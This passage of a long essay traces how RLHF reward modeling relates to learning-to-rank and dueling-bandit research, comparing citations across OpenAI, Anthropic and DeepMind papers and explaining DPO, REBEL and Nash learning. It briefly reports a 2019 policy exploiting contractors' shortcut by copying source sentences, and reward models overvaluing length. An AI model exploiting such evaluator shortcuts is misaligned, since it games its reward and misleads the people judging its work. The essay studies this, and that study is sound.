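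In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) turned the method into a research program for making AI systems do what their users intend. In their program, the reward model learns what to achieve and the policy learns how to achieve it. They assume that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. For tasks too complex for a person to judge alone, they propose using systems trained this way to help people evaluate the next system.

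"Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences" cites Akrour's 2012 and 2014 papers among many works on learning from feedback, but it cites nothing by Joachims or Yue, and not RankNet. It also cites the economist Paul Samuelson's 1938 paper on consumer behavior when suggesting that people are often unaware of their own preferences and may find it easier to communicate them through revealed preferences. Joachims and colleagues had drawn on the same theory to interpret clicks, so the two lines of research share a source in economics that each found independently.

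## From summarization to InstructGPT: a citation that appeared and vanished

OpenAI's 2020 paper on summarization credits research on search for its reward model. Its 2019 paper on training language models with human feedback does not, and neither does its 2022 paper on InstructGPT. The three papers use nearly the same method and share several authors, so comparing them is a useful test of how much the presence or absence of a citation reveals about where an idea came from.

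### Choosing one text out of four

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the 2017 method, previously used for robots and video games, to text. The experiments started with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time. In some, the model continued passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and in others it summarized news articles or Reddit posts.

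For each prompt, a contractor saw four candidate texts and picked the best. Reading the prompt took time, so the researchers wanted more than one comparison from each reading. A pick ranks the winner above the other three but leaves those three unordered. The predicted chance of picking text A is the exponential of A's score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores. This formula is the first step of the Plackett-Luce model. If A scores 2 and the others score 1, 0 and 0, A's chance is 61%.

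Ziegler and colleagues credit Christiano and colleagues for the idea of asking people to choose, although Christiano's 2017 experiments used pairs. They also had their own reason to avoid scores. In an earlier version, contractors rated each text from 1 to 10, which made it hard to tell who was doing the job well. Two good contractors could use the scale differently, and someone who always answered 7 or 8 could pass the quality checks. The ratings also drifted during training as people got used to better texts. Search researchers had found some of the same problems with grades, but these complaints clearly come from Ziegler and colleagues' experience of running a labeling operation.

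With 5,000 choices per style, people preferred the trained model's cheerful continuations to the original model's 88% of the time, and its descriptive ones 86% of the time. Using 20,000 choices brought no clear improvement.

The summaries turned out worse. After training on 60,000 choices, the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Contractors still preferred its summaries to those written by people, by 96% to 4% on Reddit and 84% to 16% on news. The researchers suspected that some contractors used copying as a quick check for accuracy. Copying did help accuracy, and the researchers judged 26 of 30 of the model's Reddit summaries accurate, against 8 of 30 from a model trained to imitate human summaries. But the reward model had also learned the contractors' shortcut, much as a search engine trained on clicks can learn users' trust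 in high positions.

One of the tests closely resembles interleaving. To track progress, Ziegler and colleagues showed a contractor two texts from the original model and two from the current one, and counted how often the contractor picked a text from each model. Team-draft interleaving credits clicks in the same way. In the final evaluations, the researchers also shuffled the texts so that position favored neither model. However, they cite no work on interleaving, and anyone who wanted to compare two models and already had a form with four options could have thought of this test.

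### Deciding what to label

Dueling bandit algorithms use the results so far to choose the next pair. Ziegler and colleagues' system could have done the same, because in most of their summarization experiments it collected labels during training. It sent contractors new texts from the current policy, retrained the reward model 19 times over a run, and paused if the labels fell behind schedule. Three-quarters of the new labels were due in the first half of the run. Contractors preferred the resulting summaries to those from a policy trained only on labels of the original model's texts, by 64% to 36% on Reddit and 65% to 35% on news. The researchers warned, however, that their human evaluations were noisy.

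The system was also difficult to run. A bug in any one part could break the whole training process, and by the time quality checks identified a careless contractor, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. The researchers decided to collect labels in large batches in future. They suggested choosing each batch by active learning, which means picking the examples that will teach a model the most. They cited four papers on ways to do this, including measuring the model's uncertainty and looking for examples unlike those already labeled, but did not test any of these methods.

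Batch active learning aims for an accurate reward model, the goal that Akrour criticized in the 2017 system, whereas dueling bandit algorithms aim to find the best option. Ziegler and colleagues' plan partly avoids this problem because each batch would come from the latest policy, so contractors would compare better texts as the policy improved. Batches also make it hard to use algorithms such as RUCB unmodified, because they use each result to choose the next pair. Dudík and colleagues had defended random comparisons on similar practical grounds.

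The 2019 reference list contains nothing by Joachims, Yue or Burges, nor does it include Liu's textbook on learning to rank. Two of the listed papers have "bandit" in their titles, but both are about machine translation.

### The credit to learning to rank

Six of the eight people who wrote the 2019 paper worked on the next one, with three new colleagues. Stiennon and colleagues replaced the four-way choice with a choice between two summaries and collected their labels in batches. They also trained the contractors more carefully, discussed difficult cases with them in a shared chat room, and dismissed the weakest ones. Before seeing the post, a contractor wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the original. The contractor then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how confident they were.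 The reward model's loss uses only which summary was preferred, although RankNet's version could have used the confidence as well.

On a sample of comparisons, the contractors agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. On another sample, taking the majority view of three contractors instead of a single answer raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The researchers still usually asked only one person about each pair so that they could cover more pairs. By contrast, the algorithms for a short list of options repeat a duel until the winner is clear. A reward model can learn from one noisy answer per pair because it combines evidence from many pairs.

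The final dataset had 64,832 comparisons. In 61% of cases, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the ones Reddit users had written for their own posts. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate those users, the figure was 43%.

Part of this success came from length. The trained models wrote longer summaries, which can cover more of a post, and adjusting for length lowered their win rates by about five percentage points. The larger, 6.7-billion-parameter model still won about 65% of the time after the adjustment. The reward model also overvalued length. When contractors improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

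Search researchers had spent years on the comparable problem of position bias. Search engineers can measure the effect of position by moving a page without changing it, but lengthening a summary changes what it says, and readers may have good reason to like the extra detail. The methods for correcting position bias therefore don't carry over directly. Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for length when they evaluated their models, not in the loss that trained the reward model.

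"Learning to summarize from human feedback" acknowledges search research more clearly than any other paper in this series. Its discussion of related work includes the statement "Our reward modeling approach was developed in prior work on learning to rank", with a citation to Liu's textbook. It also cites Joachims's papers of 2002 and 2005 as examples of learning to rank from clicks.

This wording is strong because it names a specific part of the system and the field that developed it, but it doesn't explain how the idea reached OpenAI. Stiennon and colleagues describe their approach as similar to the one from 2019. That approach already had a reward model, and the paper describing it credited no ranking research. The researchers may have known about the connection all along, or they may have noticed it after building the system. Switching from four options to two could have made the connection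 easier to notice, because it turned their loss into the one Liu's book works through.

Stiennon and colleagues credit work on search with a way to learn a score, but not with a way to choose what to compare. They justify collecting comparisons instead of ratings by citing a 2019 method for evaluating chatbots, not the experiments on search results. They cite two of Joachims's papers on clicks but no paper on dueling bandits, which he and Yue had studied since 2009. The word "bandit" does appear in their reference list, in titles about summarization, translation and semantic parsing.

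### When the sentence entered the paper

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, published its four reviews under the title *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020). None of the reviewers asks for a citation to work on ranking or search. Such a request would have made this citation much weaker evidence, because authors sometimes add a citation when a reviewer asks for it. The reviewers trace the method to Ziegler and colleagues' paper and to a 2019 paper by Florian Böhm and colleagues, who had trained a summarization model on human ratings. Two reviewers complain that the method is not new.

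One reviewer did ask for more discussion of other ways to improve summaries, and the published version by Stiennon and colleagues has a sentence on this. Another version lacks that sentence and states that OpenAI cannot yet release its data, so this version is apparently earlier. The sentence about learning to rank is identical in both versions.

The reviewers read a slightly different text from the earlier version, because one of them quotes a phrase about a "high-touch relationship with labelers" where that version has "hands-on". But their reviews give a clue about what the submission cited. The paper lists its references alphabetically, and the reviewers refer to Böhm's paper as number 3. In the later versions, the two works before it are a paper on translation and the 1994 paper by Bartell and colleagues on combining search systems, which is cited in the sentence about ranking. If the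 submission listed the same two works first, it probably had that sentence too. This isn't proof, because a different reference could have been there, but it is much more likely that the authors included the credit on their own initiative than that a reviewer requested it.

One review also suggests that the credit was useful, because at least one expert reader in 2020 did not find the reward model's design obvious. The reviewer was confused that the model looks at one summary at a time, since it then could not tell whether that summary was better than another, and suggested having people judge summaries one at a time. RankNet had learned from comparisons while scoring items individually since 2005.

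### Clicks as a source and as a warning

In discussing the wider effects of their work, Stiennon and colleagues also write that many systems optimize a simple measure that only roughly matches what their designers want, such as YouTube recommendations that promote click-bait. They hope that training on human preferences will help with such problems.

The two references to clicks are compatible, because the first concerns a method for learning scores and the second the goal those scores represent. Joachims had also warned against counting each click as a vote for a page. But his remedy, reading clicks as comparisons, would not remove click-bait. Someone who skips two accurate headlines and clicks a misleading one has produced two comparisons in favor of the misleading one. The preferences inferred with his rule matched those of judges who had read the full pages slightly less often than those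 of judges who had seen only the summaries on the results page, as one would expect if some results look better than they are.

OpenAI's contractors read both summaries in full before choosing, which removes this source of error. But paid judges also take shortcuts, and the copied sentences of 2019 had shown that a policy can learn to exploit them, just as a headline writer can exploit curiosity.

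### InstructGPT and its simple robots

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from summaries to almost any written instruction. They describe RLHF as originally "developed for training simple robots in simulated environments and Atari games", citing the 2017 and 2018 papers, and then discuss its use in summarization.

The 2022 paper then closely follows the 2020 paper's list of work that used human feedback, covering dialogue, translation, semantic parsing, story generation, review generation and evidence extraction in the same order. The 2020 paper credits learning to rank in the next sentence, but the 2022 paper omits that credit and moves on to using written feedback to improve GPT-3's prompts. Its reference list includes neither Liu's textbook nor anything by Joachims, Burges or Yue.

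The wording that introduces the list changed too. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues wrote only that people had also used human feedback in these fields. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the work on summarization had been "influenced by" this use. Taken literally, the two lists would imply that story generation became an influence on RLHF between 2020 and 2022 and that learning to rank stopped being one. It is risky to read much into the change, since nothing in the later paper explains the stronger claim.

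The statement about robots doesn't contradict the earlier credit, because the 2020 sentence concerned only the reward model. RLHF as a whole, with a reward model and a policy trained together, began with simulated robots and games at OpenAI and DeepMind. Ouyang and colleagues also take their loss from Stiennon and colleagues and describe it in detail, so a reader can still find the earlier credit by going back one paper.

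An arbitrary detail confirms that link. The scores have no natural zero, so the developers have to choose one. Ziegler and colleagues had set it so that the original model's texts averaged 0. Stiennon and colleagues instead set the average score of the human-written summaries to 0, and Ouyang and colleagues did the equivalent with their contractors' sample answers. The mathematics doesn't require this choice, so it is better evidence of descent than the formula. The ranking papers that OpenAI cites have no known counterpart, and a search engine wouldn't need one.

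Ouyang and colleagues also use the word "bandit" without a citation. They call their training setup a bandit environment because each episode ends after the policy answers one prompt and receives a reward. The reward is a number from the reward model, so this is the ordinary bandit problem with prompts as context. People's comparisons could have made it a dueling bandit, but people finish making them before this stage begins.

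InstructGPT also differs from learning from clicks in who judges the results. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, but contractors judged the answers, and Ouyang and colleagues point out that a contractor may misread what the customer wanted. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on the choices of four-fifths of the contractors predicted the remaining contractors' choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the contractors in the training group. So the reward models had learned more than the habits of particular contractors. But these results don't show whether the contractors shared the customers' preferences, whereas a search user's clicks are more direct evidence of what that user wants.

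### Anthropic's preference models

Several people who had worked on these methods at OpenAI moved to Anthropic, which published its own study of reward models before InstructGPT came out. Askell, Bai and colleagues call them "preference models" in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They train the models with the same loss as RankNet and OpenAI's reward models, and credit that loss to Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper.

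"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" examines when learning from comparisons works better than imitating good examples. On tasks where answers range from poor to excellent, such as summarization, comparisons worked much better, and their advantage often grew with model size. On tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, such as writing code that passes a set of tests, there was little difference. The paper calls the first kind of task "ranked preference modeling" and takes its summarization data from Stiennon and colleagues. Its discussion of related work nevertheless cites no research on ranking search results. For learning from ranked data, it cites the 2017 paper and T-REX, a method that infers a reward from ranked demonstrations.

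Anthropic's researchers also faced the question of whether to train on pairs or whole lists, which search researchers had debated for years. They turned each multiple-choice question in one dataset into a single pair by matching the right answer with a random wrong one. They noted that training on all the options at once might work better, but they did not try it. In 2007, Cao and colleagues had argued for using whole lists.

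Their test of finished models also has a parallel in search. People talking to the assistant saw two replies at each turn and chose one. Askell and colleagues call this A/B testing, but showing both replies to the same person is closer to interleaving. They used about 6,000 of these choices to calculate the models' Elo scores, with the same loss that trained the preference models. A 100-point lead means people choose that model's reply 64% of the time.

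This work was closer to Joachims's than OpenAI's had been in that it used signs of preference the public had already left. High-quality comparisons are expensive, so Askell and colleagues first trained their preference models on millions of pairs from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. The Wikipedia pairs came from edits that undid suspected vandalism. This extra stage made the larger models learn faster from small sets of new comparisons. Joachims had turned to search logs for a similar reason, but almost any developer short of data would have the same motive.

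They also expected better preference models to improve "bandit-type RL", meaning reinforcement learning with one answer and one reward per prompt. As in the InstructGPT paper, "bandit" here does not refer to dueling bandits.

### What a missing citation can show

| Paper | Ranking research cited | Bandit research cited | Origin that the authors give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | None | Machine translation | The 2017 paper, for having people choose between outputs |
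| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Liu's textbook, Joachims (2002 and 2005), Bartell, Fuhr | Summarization, translation and parsing | Ziegler and Böhm for the approach, learning to rank for the reward model |
| Askell and colleagues, 2021 | None in the discussion of related work | None in the discussion of related work | The 2017 paper, for the loss |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | None | Semantic parsing | Robots and Atari games for RLHF, Ziegler and Stiennon for the method |

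OpenAI's researchers must have known about the ranking literature when they left it out in 2022, because Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu, Ryan Lowe and Paul Christiano had also co-written the 2020 paper, which cited it. Dario Amodei co-wrote both the 2020 paper and Anthropic's. Lack of space is an unlikely reason for the omission, since the InstructGPT paper cites about 90 works. More probably, the authors regarded the reward model as an established method by then. They organized their discussion around alignment, following instructions and the harms of language models, and ranking search results didn't fit naturally among those topics.

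The missing citation in 2019 is harder to interpret. That year's reward model already worked much like the one that OpenAI credited to learning to rank a year later, so it may have been related to that field even without a citation. But the later credit doesn't show that the researchers had ranking in mind when they built the first version. They cited work in statistics and psychology for the formula they used in 2017, and nothing in the 2019 paper suggests that they had since changed its source.

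These cases also weaken any argument based on the lack of citations to dueling bandits research. If Christiano could leave out ranking research he had credited two years earlier, he could also have left out a bandit paper he had read.

A missing citation is more informative when researchers discuss the same problem and cite other people's solutions. Ziegler and colleagues did this when they considered which texts to send to contractors. They cite four papers on active learning but none on using earlier results to choose the next comparisons, the central question of the dueling bandit literature. Stiennon and colleagues had an equally good opportunity to cite that literature when they cited Joachims. Dueling bandits therefore probably played no part in how OpenAI chose its comparisons in 2019 and 2020, even if some of the researchers knew about them.

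## Dueling bandits in language-model training since 2023

The main design of RLHF was already settled when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. From 2023 on, researchers described that design in terms of dueling bandits, and a few used ideas from the bandit literature to change it. Their papers came too late to shape the first RLHF systems, but they show how much of the older theory applies to language models.

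### Training without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, merged the last two steps of RLHF, fitting a reward model and training the language model against it. Their method, DPO, keeps the usual goal of a high reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A constant, β, sets the size of the penalty. For any reward function, a known formula gives the language model that best meets this goal:

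new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(reward / β) / *Z*

*Z* is the same for every answer to a prompt and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The starting model gives A 20% of the time and B 80%, and A's reward is 1 higher. With β = 1, the odds of A against B go from 1:4 to about 2.7:4, so the best model gives A about 40% of the time.

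For a real prompt, calculating *Z* would mean adding up every possible answer, which nobody can do. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by using the formula backwards. If A's odds against B have risen 2.7-fold, A's reward must be 1 higher than B's, whatever *Z* is. The language model's own probabilities therefore imply a reward gap between any two answers to the same prompt:

gap = β × [log(new / old probability of the preferred answer) − log(new / old probability of the rejected answer)]

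DPO puts this gap into the loss −log σ(gap), which RankNet and OpenAI's reward models also use. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one. With β = 1, the model predicts that people choose the preferred answer 80% of the time. With β = 0.1, it predicts 53%, and reaching 80% would require the preferred answer's probability to rise about a million-fold relative to the rejected one's. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so a relative rise of 15% per word is enough over 100 words.

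The slope of the loss is larger for pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order, as in RankNet. Without this weighting, the language model could degenerate. DPO needs no separate reward model, and the language model doesn't have to generate text during training. But *Z* cancels only if both answers belong to the same prompt, so DPO could not have learned directly from the 2017 clips, which usually began in different situations.

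Using OpenAI's Reddit comparisons, Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO against PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that most RLHF systems used. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. Human judges who directly compared the two methods' summaries preferred DPO's 58% of the time. The largest models in these tests had about 6 billion parameters.

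The paper's related-work section discusses contextual dueling bandits, citing Yue and colleagues' paper on the K-armed problem and Dudík and colleagues' 2015 paper. It explains that the theory replaces the best policy with a von Neumann winner, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. It also notes a difference from its own setting, which is that a dueling bandit receives labels while it learns, whereas language models usually learn from a fixed batch of labels.

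The derivation of DPO does not depend on the bandit papers. Rafailov and colleagues credit the formula for the best model to earlier work on reinforcement learning with a penalty, and the choice model to Bradley and Terry. They describe RLHF for language as combining two lines of research, reinforcement learning for language models and general methods for learning from human preferences. Their examples of the second are the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues and a study of robots that hand objects to people. They treat dueling bandits as a neighboring field with a similar problem, and they explain how the two problems differ.

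### Prompts as contexts, responses as options

The translation between the two fields is simple:

| Contextual dueling bandit | Language-model training |
|---|---|
| Context | Prompt |
| Option | A complete response |
| Duel | A labeller's choice between two responses |
| Policy | The language model |

The first difficulty is the number of options. A vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10^470 possible responses of just 100 fragments. The regret bound that Dudík and colleagues proved grows with the square root of the number of options, so it is too large to be useful for a language model. Any useful guarantee has to assume that similar responses have similar value, so that comparing two of them also provides information about others.

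The penalty for moving away from the starting model also changes which policy is best. In an ordinary dueling bandit problem, if one option beats all the others, the best policy always chooses it. In the example with two answers, A is better, but the best policy gives it only 40% of the time. Halving β raises this to 65%, and it approaches 100% only as β approaches zero.

Fixed data matters most in practice. A bandit algorithm can try an option to reduce uncertainty about it, but a model trained on an old batch of comparisons gets no feedback on the answers it has since learned to write. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) compared four methods on the Reddit data. The table gives the percentage of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to human-written ones.

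| Method | What it learned from | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | The fixed human comparisons | 42.7 | 53.7 |
| Iterative DPO | New summaries, with winners chosen by a reward model | 47.2 | 63.1 |
| PPO | New summaries, scored by a reward model | 51.7 | 67.4 |
| REBEL | New summaries, with score gaps from a reward model | 55.1 | 70.2 |

REBEL, the researchers' own method, computes a reward gap from the language model's probabilities, as DPO does, but trains that gap to match the difference between two scores instead of a win or a loss. If the reward model scores one summary 2 and another 1, REBEL adjusts the language model until the gap computed from its probabilities is close to 1. REBEL also ran faster than PPO and used less memory, because PPO trains a second network alongside the language model.

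DPO and iterative DPO use the same loss, so most of the difference between them probably comes from the new summaries. These results contradict the earlier finding that DPO beats PPO. Gao and colleagues used different models and settings, so the two studies do not show which method is better in general, but DPO's 2023 advantage clearly did not hold in every setting.

### Two theorems

Zhu and colleagues studied what a fixed batch can guarantee. Their remedy for overrated answers was to lower the scores of those with little data behind them, and their main theorem states how well this works. If the reward is a weighted sum of *d* features and the developer has *n* comparisons, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting policy falls short of the best one by an amount proportional to:

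√((*d* + log(1/δ)) / *n*)

Quadrupling the number of comparisons therefore halves the shortfall. The guarantee holds only if the data cover the kinds of answers the best policy would give.

Zhu and colleagues' proof about RLHF relies on a result from research on dueling bandits and reinforcement learning. According to this result, the estimated scores become accurate for the features on which the compared answers differed. If both answers in every pair had the same length, for example, one could not learn from the comparisons how much people value length. Zhu and colleagues point out that most dueling-bandit research aims to limit regret during learning, while they want a good policy at the end.

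Zhu and colleagues also call the standard way of fitting a reward model "the learning-to-rank algorithm". They list the 2017 paper and InstructGPT beside Liu's textbook and Cao and colleagues' work on lists, although neither the 2017 paper nor InstructGPT cites any ranking research. The classification is mathematically correct, but Zhu and colleagues made it after both papers appeared, so it is not evidence of what OpenAI's researchers had read.

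Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, asked whether learning from comparisons is harder than learning from rewards. They designed an interface that turns comparisons into rewards, so that a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can use them without modification. It keeps a set of all the reward functions that still fit the comparisons so far. When the algorithm asks for the reward of some behavior, the interface does the following:

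1. It checks how much better each reward function in the set rates this behavior than a fixed reference behavior.
2. If the functions nearly agree, it returns the answer from any of them and asks nobody.
3. If they disagree, it has people compare the two behaviors several times and converts the share of wins into a reward gap. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a share of 73% becomes a gap of 1.
4. It removes the reward functions that no longer fit.

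Wang and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy after as many trials as it would need with real rewards. The number of human comparisons depends on how complicated the possible reward functions are and how accurate the rewards must be, but not on how many trials the algorithm runs. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had made the same argument for using a reward model, based on cost and experience, and Wang and colleagues proved a version of it. Wang and colleagues' interface would be hard to build for a large neural network, since nobody could store every network that fits the data. The three reward models used in 2017 were a rough substitute for storing them all, and people were also asked to compare pairs on which those models' predictions differed.

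The theorem requires some noise in people's choices. Suppose the judges never make mistakes and prefer A to B and B to C. One policy always gives B, while another gives A half the time and C half the time. Which policy has the higher average reward depends on whether B's reward is above or below the midpoint between A's and C's, but error-free comparisons show only the order of the rewards. With noisy judges, the developer can work out the gaps between rewards from the win rates, provided the developer knows how a gap translates into a win rate. Wang and colleagues showed that without this knowledge, the best policy can be impossible to identify.

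Wang and colleagues treat dueling bandits as the single-step case of their problem. They trace the model of hidden values to Yue and Joachims, the Condorcet winner to Zoghi and colleagues, and an earlier reduction from comparisons to rewards to Ailon, Karnin and Joachims. For preferences that fit no reward function, they aim for the von Neumann winner, which they credit to Dudík and colleagues. These citations are among the clearest links from the search literature to RLHF theory.

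### Nash learning from human feedback

Researchers at Google DeepMind then made that winner the target for training a language model. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replaced the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts which one people prefer. Their goal is the policy π with the best result against its strongest rival π′:

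maximize over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)

The solution is the von Neumann winner, which Munos and colleagues call by its more general name in game theory, a Nash equilibrium.

Munos and colleagues show that policies can form a cycle even when everyone agrees about individual answers. Suppose answers are numbers and higher is always better. One policy picks at random from 2, 4 and 9, a second from 1, 6 and 8, and a third from 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each five times out of nine.

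They also object that when a policy maximizes a single score, a small change in the population can change its answers completely. In an example like theirs, 30% of people prefer answer B to A, 35% prefer A to C, and 35% prefer C to B. Each group chooses at random within the other two pairs. A reward model scores A slightly above the others, so the policy always answers A. If the first group grew to slightly more than a third, the policy would switch entirely to B. The Nash equilibrium gives A and B 35% of the time each and C 30%, and shifts only slightly as the groups change. A mixture seems reasonable for matters of taste, but less so if one of the answers is false.

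Their algorithm, Nash-MD, adds a penalty for leaving the starting model and trains against a moving opponent. The opponent is a mixture of the current model and the starting one. In each update, the algorithm computes:

new probability of a response ∝ its probability in the mixture × exp(η × its win rate against the mixture)

The symbol ∝ means that the results are then scaled to add up to 1, and η sets the size of the step. Take the three groups above, a starting model that gives each answer a third of the time, and a current model that gives A too often. With η = 1 and a weight of 0.25 on the starting model, one update looks like this:

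| Answer | Current model | Mixture | Win rate against the mixture | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 53% | 51% | 54% |
| B | 20% | 23% | 54% | 24% |
| C | 20% | 23% | 45% | 22% |

Mixing pulls the model back toward its starting point, and the win rates then favor B, which most people prefer to the overused A.

Munos and colleagues proved that the distance between the model itself and the equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1 / *T* after *T* updates. Many earlier methods, including those of Dudík and colleagues, guarantee this only for the average of all the policies from training. A search engine could keep many small rankers to form such an average, but keeping many copies of a language model would take a huge amount of memory. The proof covers policies stored as a table of probabilities, and the version for neural networks only approximates the update.

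In an experiment on summarization, the best version gave the starting model a weight of 0.125 in the mixture. Google's language model PaLM 2 Large, acting as judge, preferred this version's summaries to those of an ordinary RLHF model 59.8% of the time. A version trained only against its current self won 48.9% of such comparisons, and one trained only against the starting model won 14.8%. Munos and colleagues did not present this as proof that their approach is better, because the reward model and the preference model may have differed in quality and they had not tuned the methods carefully. The experiment is stronger evidence for using a mixed opponent than for replacing the reward model.

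Their paper mentions dueling bandits but does not cite Yue and colleagues, Dudík and colleagues, or Christiano's post. Christiano had recommended both a model that judges two outputs together and the same equilibrium in that post about seven years earlier. The paper does cite Wang and colleagues, who credit Dudík and colleagues, so the idea had at least one route from the bandit literature to their paper. Kaufmann and colleagues call Wang and colleagues the first to consider this form of RLHF, a claim that leaves out Christiano's post.

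### Self-play with a single model

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sought the same equilibrium with a simpler method. They argue that earlier methods such as Sparring, which ran two learners against each other, saw little practical use because training two neural networks this way is unstable and storing both takes a lot of memory. They proved that one learner is enough, because two players that start with the same policy and use the same algorithm face the same opponent, make the same updates and so stay identical.

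In each update of self-play preference optimization, the current policy produces several behaviors and a judge compares them in pairs. Each behavior's reward depends on the share of its comparisons it wins, on a scale from −1 for none to 1 for all. If four behaviors win three, two, one and none of their three comparisons, their rewards are 1, ⅓, −⅓ and −1. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy on these rewards. As the policy improves, each behavior is compared with better ones, so a behavior that earned a high reward early in training may earn a low one later.

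The guarantee applies to the average of the policies produced during training, which approaches the equilibrium as fast as the underlying algorithm's average regret falls. Convergence is faster if one policy clearly beats all the others, so allowing for preference cycles does little to slow training when there are none.

Swamy and colleagues tested the method on small problems with three options and on simulated robots, with programs in place of human judges. When preferences were cyclic, the method found almost exactly the right mixture of options, while training with a reward model produced a policy that chose one option nearly all the time. When a hidden reward determined the preferences, the method matched or beat a reward model that kept learning throughout training. When they flipped some of the answers at random, the method did noticeably worse than the reward model on some tasks,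 since a reward model averages out errors across many comparisons. The experiments did not include language models, where this weakness could matter a great deal because human judgments are noisy.

Unlike Munos and colleagues, they credit the dueling-bandit literature in detail. They call Yue and colleagues' paper seminal and build on Dudík and colleagues' analysis, but use the older name "minimax winner" because the idea originated in social choice theory. They do not cite Christiano's post. A table in their paper also lists Yue and Joachims's algorithm for tuning search engines as a type of RLHF, although it was published in 2009, eight years before OpenAI and DeepMind's paper. Like Zhu and colleagues' description of RLHF as learning to rank, this label was applied in retrospect and is not evidence of influence.

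Researchers have since adapted the approach to language models. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a similarly named method, SPPO, as a special case of Nash learning. In SPPO, the model generates several responses to a prompt, a judge estimates how often each would beat the others, and training raises the probability of those that win more than half the time. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that a simple form of self-play converges but may be unstable, then added a stabilizing step and tested the method on large language models. Work on variants continued with *S-SPPO* (2026). The publication of these research methods doesn't establish whether developers use them to train commercial chatbots.

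### Choosing which pairs to label

Bandit algorithms can also choose which comparisons to collect. OpenAI and DeepMind had made little progress on this problem in 2017.

*Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (2023) proposed using Thompson sampling. Developers keep several versions of the language model, each representing a different guess about what people want. For each prompt, they pick one version at random to write both of the responses that a person compares.

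*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) went further by adopting Wu and Liu's Double Thompson Sampling, which makes a separate random draw for each side of a duel. Its reward model is an epistemic neural network, which also represents how uncertain its predictions are. In each draw, a response's probability of being picked equals its estimated chance of being the best one available. Suppose response A has a 60% chance of being the best, B 30% and C 10%. If the system repeats the second draw until it gets a different response, people compare A with B 71% of the time, A with C 22% and B with C 8%. Choosing pairs uniformly at random would use each pair a third of the time.

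Unlike the original algorithm, this one requires the two responses to be different, which makes sense for a laboratory that pays for every comparison.

In the experiments, this method reached high performance with "far fewer queries" than a system that did not adapt its choice of pairs, and it was the best of the methods tested. The result partly answers the question left open in 2017. Concentrating on pairs that could contain the best response can save labels, even though choosing pairs by disagreement alone had failed. The researchers borrowed the specific algorithm from the dueling-bandit literature and cited its source.

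### Researchers who worked on both

Rémi Munos, then at the French research institute INRIA in Lille, co-wrote the 2013 paper by Zoghi and colleagues that introduced RUCB. Ten years later, at Google DeepMind, he was first author of the paper on Nash learning. He knew the dueling-bandit literature first-hand, yet the Nash learning paper doesn't cite even his own contribution to it. The omission of his own work makes this a stronger warning about missing citations than the case of InstructGPT.

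The omission may still reflect where the method came from. RUCB assumes that one option beats all the others, an assumption that Nash learning drops. The Nash learning paper builds on mirror descent and on research into computing equilibria, including papers from 2020 and 2021 that Munos co-wrote on games where players have hidden information. His work on dueling bandits may have made the problem familiar, but his work on games better explains the solution.

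Thorsten Joachims wrote *REBEL* with nine others, including Gokul Swamy, the first author of the paper on self-play. *REBEL* uses DPO's step from probabilities to rewards, and Gao and colleagues describe the method as a generalization of natural policy gradient, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. It learns from the difference between two responses to the same prompt, much as Joachims's ranking SVM learned from the difference between two pages for the same query. But REBEL uses the difference to cancel *Z*, so the resemblance alone doesn't show that the idea came from ranking. Joachims's influence is easier to see in an extension of REBEL to cyclic preferences. The extension follows Swamy and colleagues' work on self-play, which builds on the dueling-bandit research that Joachims and Yue began.

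Yue had moved toward reinforcement learning before either of them worked on language models. In 2020, he co-wrote a paper that extended dueling bandits to tasks with many steps, and another on adjusting the gait of a robotic exoskeleton to its wearer's preferences. Both the Nash learning paper and the self-play paper cite the dueling bandits paper. By 2020, OpenAI had already trained language models on human comparisons, so his work from that year could have influenced the later theory but not the original design.

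## Reactions and votes from chatbot users as training signals

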